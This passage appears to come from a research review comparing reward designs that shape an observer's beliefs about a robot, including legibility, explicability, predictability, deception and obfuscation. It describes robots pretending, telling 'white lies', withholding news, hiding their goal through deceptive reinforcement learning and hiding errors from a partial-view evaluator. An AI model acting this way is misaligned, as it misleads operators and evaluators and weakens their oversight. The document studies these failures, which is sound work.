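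Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that can move only left, right and down and never returns to a square. It is fetching coffee. The floor manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, but allows for other tasks. They compare four ways it could begin:

- A start that is efficient for both coffee and mail is explicable but not legible.
- A start that is efficient only for coffee is explicable and legible.
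- An inefficient start that leads to a corridor is predictable, because the robot would go down the corridor whichever goal it had. It is neither explicable nor legible.
- A long detour that puts the mail out of reach is legible by the older definition, since only coffee remains. Under the new one, it mostly makes the manager suspect another task.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the last case. Suppose the manager starts with 49.5 per cent on each delivery and 1 per cent on M₀. The detour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the robot is fetching coffee, 0 if it is delivering mail and 1 in 100 under M₀. Without M₀, the detour would make her certain of coffee. A 1 per cent prior on M₀ is enough to reduce that to 33 per cent, with 67 per cent on "something else". The same effect made the maze robot take a smaller detour when its reward included explicability.

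Predictability differs from the other two measures. The observer can know exactly where a robot is going without knowing how it will cross an open room, and in the corridor she can predict its path without knowing its goal. All three measures agree when only one sensible goal and one efficient route remain.

Predictability also differs from the other rewards because the robot controls what the observer is trying to guess. It can't change its goal or whether the passage is blocked, but it can make her forecast come true by changing its plans, as the robot that looped forever in a hidden corner did.

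The rewards also differ in how they weight the steps of the robot's path. Work on legibility puts more weight on early steps so that the observer infers the robot's goal soon. Under earlier definitions, explicability depended only on the complete path. A designer who wants the robot to be predictable only after five steps puts all the weight on step five, which leaves the robot free to act strangely before then.

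*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, includes three small online studies. In the most relevant one, participants guessed the office robot's goal. Of the 31 who saw an explicable path, 28 correctly chose coffee. Of the 30 who saw a detour that ruled out mail, 27 said the goal was neither coffee nor mail. This is strong evidence that people can reject all the goals on offer. But the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had added a plant and a rubbish bin to the map to suggest some. Every group received these hints, so it is hard to say how readily people would have thought of other tasks on their own.

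The other two studies are weaker. In one, 22 people rated a path as slightly more surprising when the map offered more good alternatives (8.2 versus 7.6 out of 10), as the theory predicts. In the other, people were about equally surprised by a path that fitted both goals and a path that fitted one. The theory predicts this too, but the study had just over 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

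In this framework, the reward for deception is the reward for legibility with the sign reversed, and obfuscation rewards the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the models. Explicability falls between honesty and deception. If the robot's real model isn't among those she considers, the most explicable behaviour follows one of the wrong models she does consider. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. They suggest a milder version, in which the robot considers only behaviour that is optimal for its real task and picks whatever best fits her expectations. They call this a lie by omission, since she keeps her mistaken belief but the robot does nothing it wouldn't already have reason to do.

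### Weights, priorities and limits

That milder version is one way to combine a belief reward with a task. The blocked passage shows how the main alternatives differ. Suppose silence takes no extra steps, pretending takes one and showing the blockage takes three, and each step lowers the reward by 1.

**A weighted sum** multiplies the belief reward by a weight w and subtracts the number of steps. When the belief reward is accuracy, the robot stays silent if w is below 30, shows the truth if w is above 30, and never pretends. When it is certainty, the robot stays silent below about 5.5, shows the truth above about 7, and pretends in between. At w = 6, for example, pretending scores −2.72, silence −2.81 and showing the truth −3. A designer who tested this robot only at weights of 5 and 10 would not see it pretend.

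Liu and colleagues point out that putting both parts of the sum on the same scale may not make the weight easier to choose, because good deception can differ only subtly from honest behaviour. In practice, part of the weighting may come from the software. In *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalise their map robot for each picture it sends. The penalty is 10 plus the number of squares still to visit on the operator's route. They chose it to offset the search's bias towards short plans, but it also affects how much a picture has to change the operator's map before the robot will send it. Nobody asked operators how much they valued a correction.

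**Putting the task first**, as Chitnis and colleagues do, removes the weight. In this example, the robot then stays silent under all five rewards because silence is quickest. If the three options took equally long, the robot would follow the bold entries in the first table and mislead her under two of the rewards. If its quickest route led towards the blocked passage, it would mislead her under all five, including accuracy. A strict order limits how much task performance the robot will give up to influence her, but does not affect whether the influence is honest.

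**A limit on the task cost** lets the robot maximize the belief reward as long as it doesn't take too many steps. Loosening the limit can make the robot less honest. With no spare steps, the certainty robot stays silent. With one or two, it pretends, because it doesn't have enough steps to show the blockage. With three, it shows the blockage.

With **a limit on her belief**, the robot instead takes as few steps as possible while keeping her belief in the true state above some level. It shows her the blockage if the level is 0.95 but stays silent if it is 0.8. Judged by its observer model, the robot never misleads her. This seems the safest of the combinations for a cooperative robot, but it works only if the robot knows the truth and predicts her belief correctly.

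**A limit on what the robot may do** needs no observer model. If the designer forbids pretending, the accuracy, certainty and change rewards favour telling the truth, and the other two favour silence. The search robot's restriction to honest probabilities and the map robot's restriction to genuine photographs are limits of this kind. Such limits are much easier to define for messages than for movements, because driving towards a blocked passage isn't a false statement and misleads only someone who draws the usual conclusion from it.

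Liu and colleagues' ambiguity rule, which forbids moves away from the real goal, uses this kind of limit to deceive. The rule avoids choosing a weight, but needs accurate Q values for every possible goal. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the rule fails when the robot has to learn these values by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, because the robot explores the wrong places during training. Their alternative, in which the robot also behaves deceptively during training, hid the goal about as well as the ambiguity rule does with a perfect model.

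### The cases side by side

The table below covers the main rewards from the earlier sections. Most of the failures it lists are behaviours that the reward favours, or at least permits, even when the planner works perfectly.

| Reward | Who is in the dark | Behaviour | Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, in full view | Observer, about the goal | Turns away from the wrong goal early | The detour can look random | Simulation, Miura and Zilberstein |
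| Legibility, partly hidden | Observer, about the goal and position | Shows itself repeatedly | May never finish without a step penalty | Simulation, Lepers and colleagues |
| Explicability | Observer, about whether the robot has a purpose | Takes an efficient route | Leaves the goal unclear | Simulation; three online studies, Sreedharan and colleagues |
| Predictability | Observer, about the next move | Avoids open rooms | Can loop forever | Simulation; 19 people, Lepers and colleagues |
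| Fall in weighted entropy | Operator and robot, about the site | Reports what it finds | Withholds news that raises doubt | Simulation, Chitnis and colleagues |
| Change in the operator's map | Operator and robot, about the maze | Sends a few well-aimed pictures | Wrong edits earn as much as right ones | Study of 10 people, Chen and colleagues |
| Agreement on the true state | Operator and robot, about an alarm | Looks, then reports | May report once and never look | Simulation, Renoux and colleagues |
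| Entropy about the goal | Observer, about the goal | Takes a route that fits several goals | Observers learn the route | Simulation; 69 people, Liu and colleagues |
| A stated belief, true or false | Simulated characters, about people and objects | Controls who sees what | The goal may require deception | Six language models and 40 people, Slater and colleagues |
| Task only, with a partner who acts | Partner, about the robot's dislike of effort | Does less, so that she does more | Partner can end up worse off | Simulation; 10 people, *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* |
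| Task plus a trust term | Partner, about the robot's reliability | Gives more honest advice | Can cost the team reward | Simulation, Guo and colleagues |
| Ratings from a partial view | Evaluator, about what the system did | Does what looks best | Hides errors or shows off | Proofs and a simulated evaluator, Lang and colleagues |
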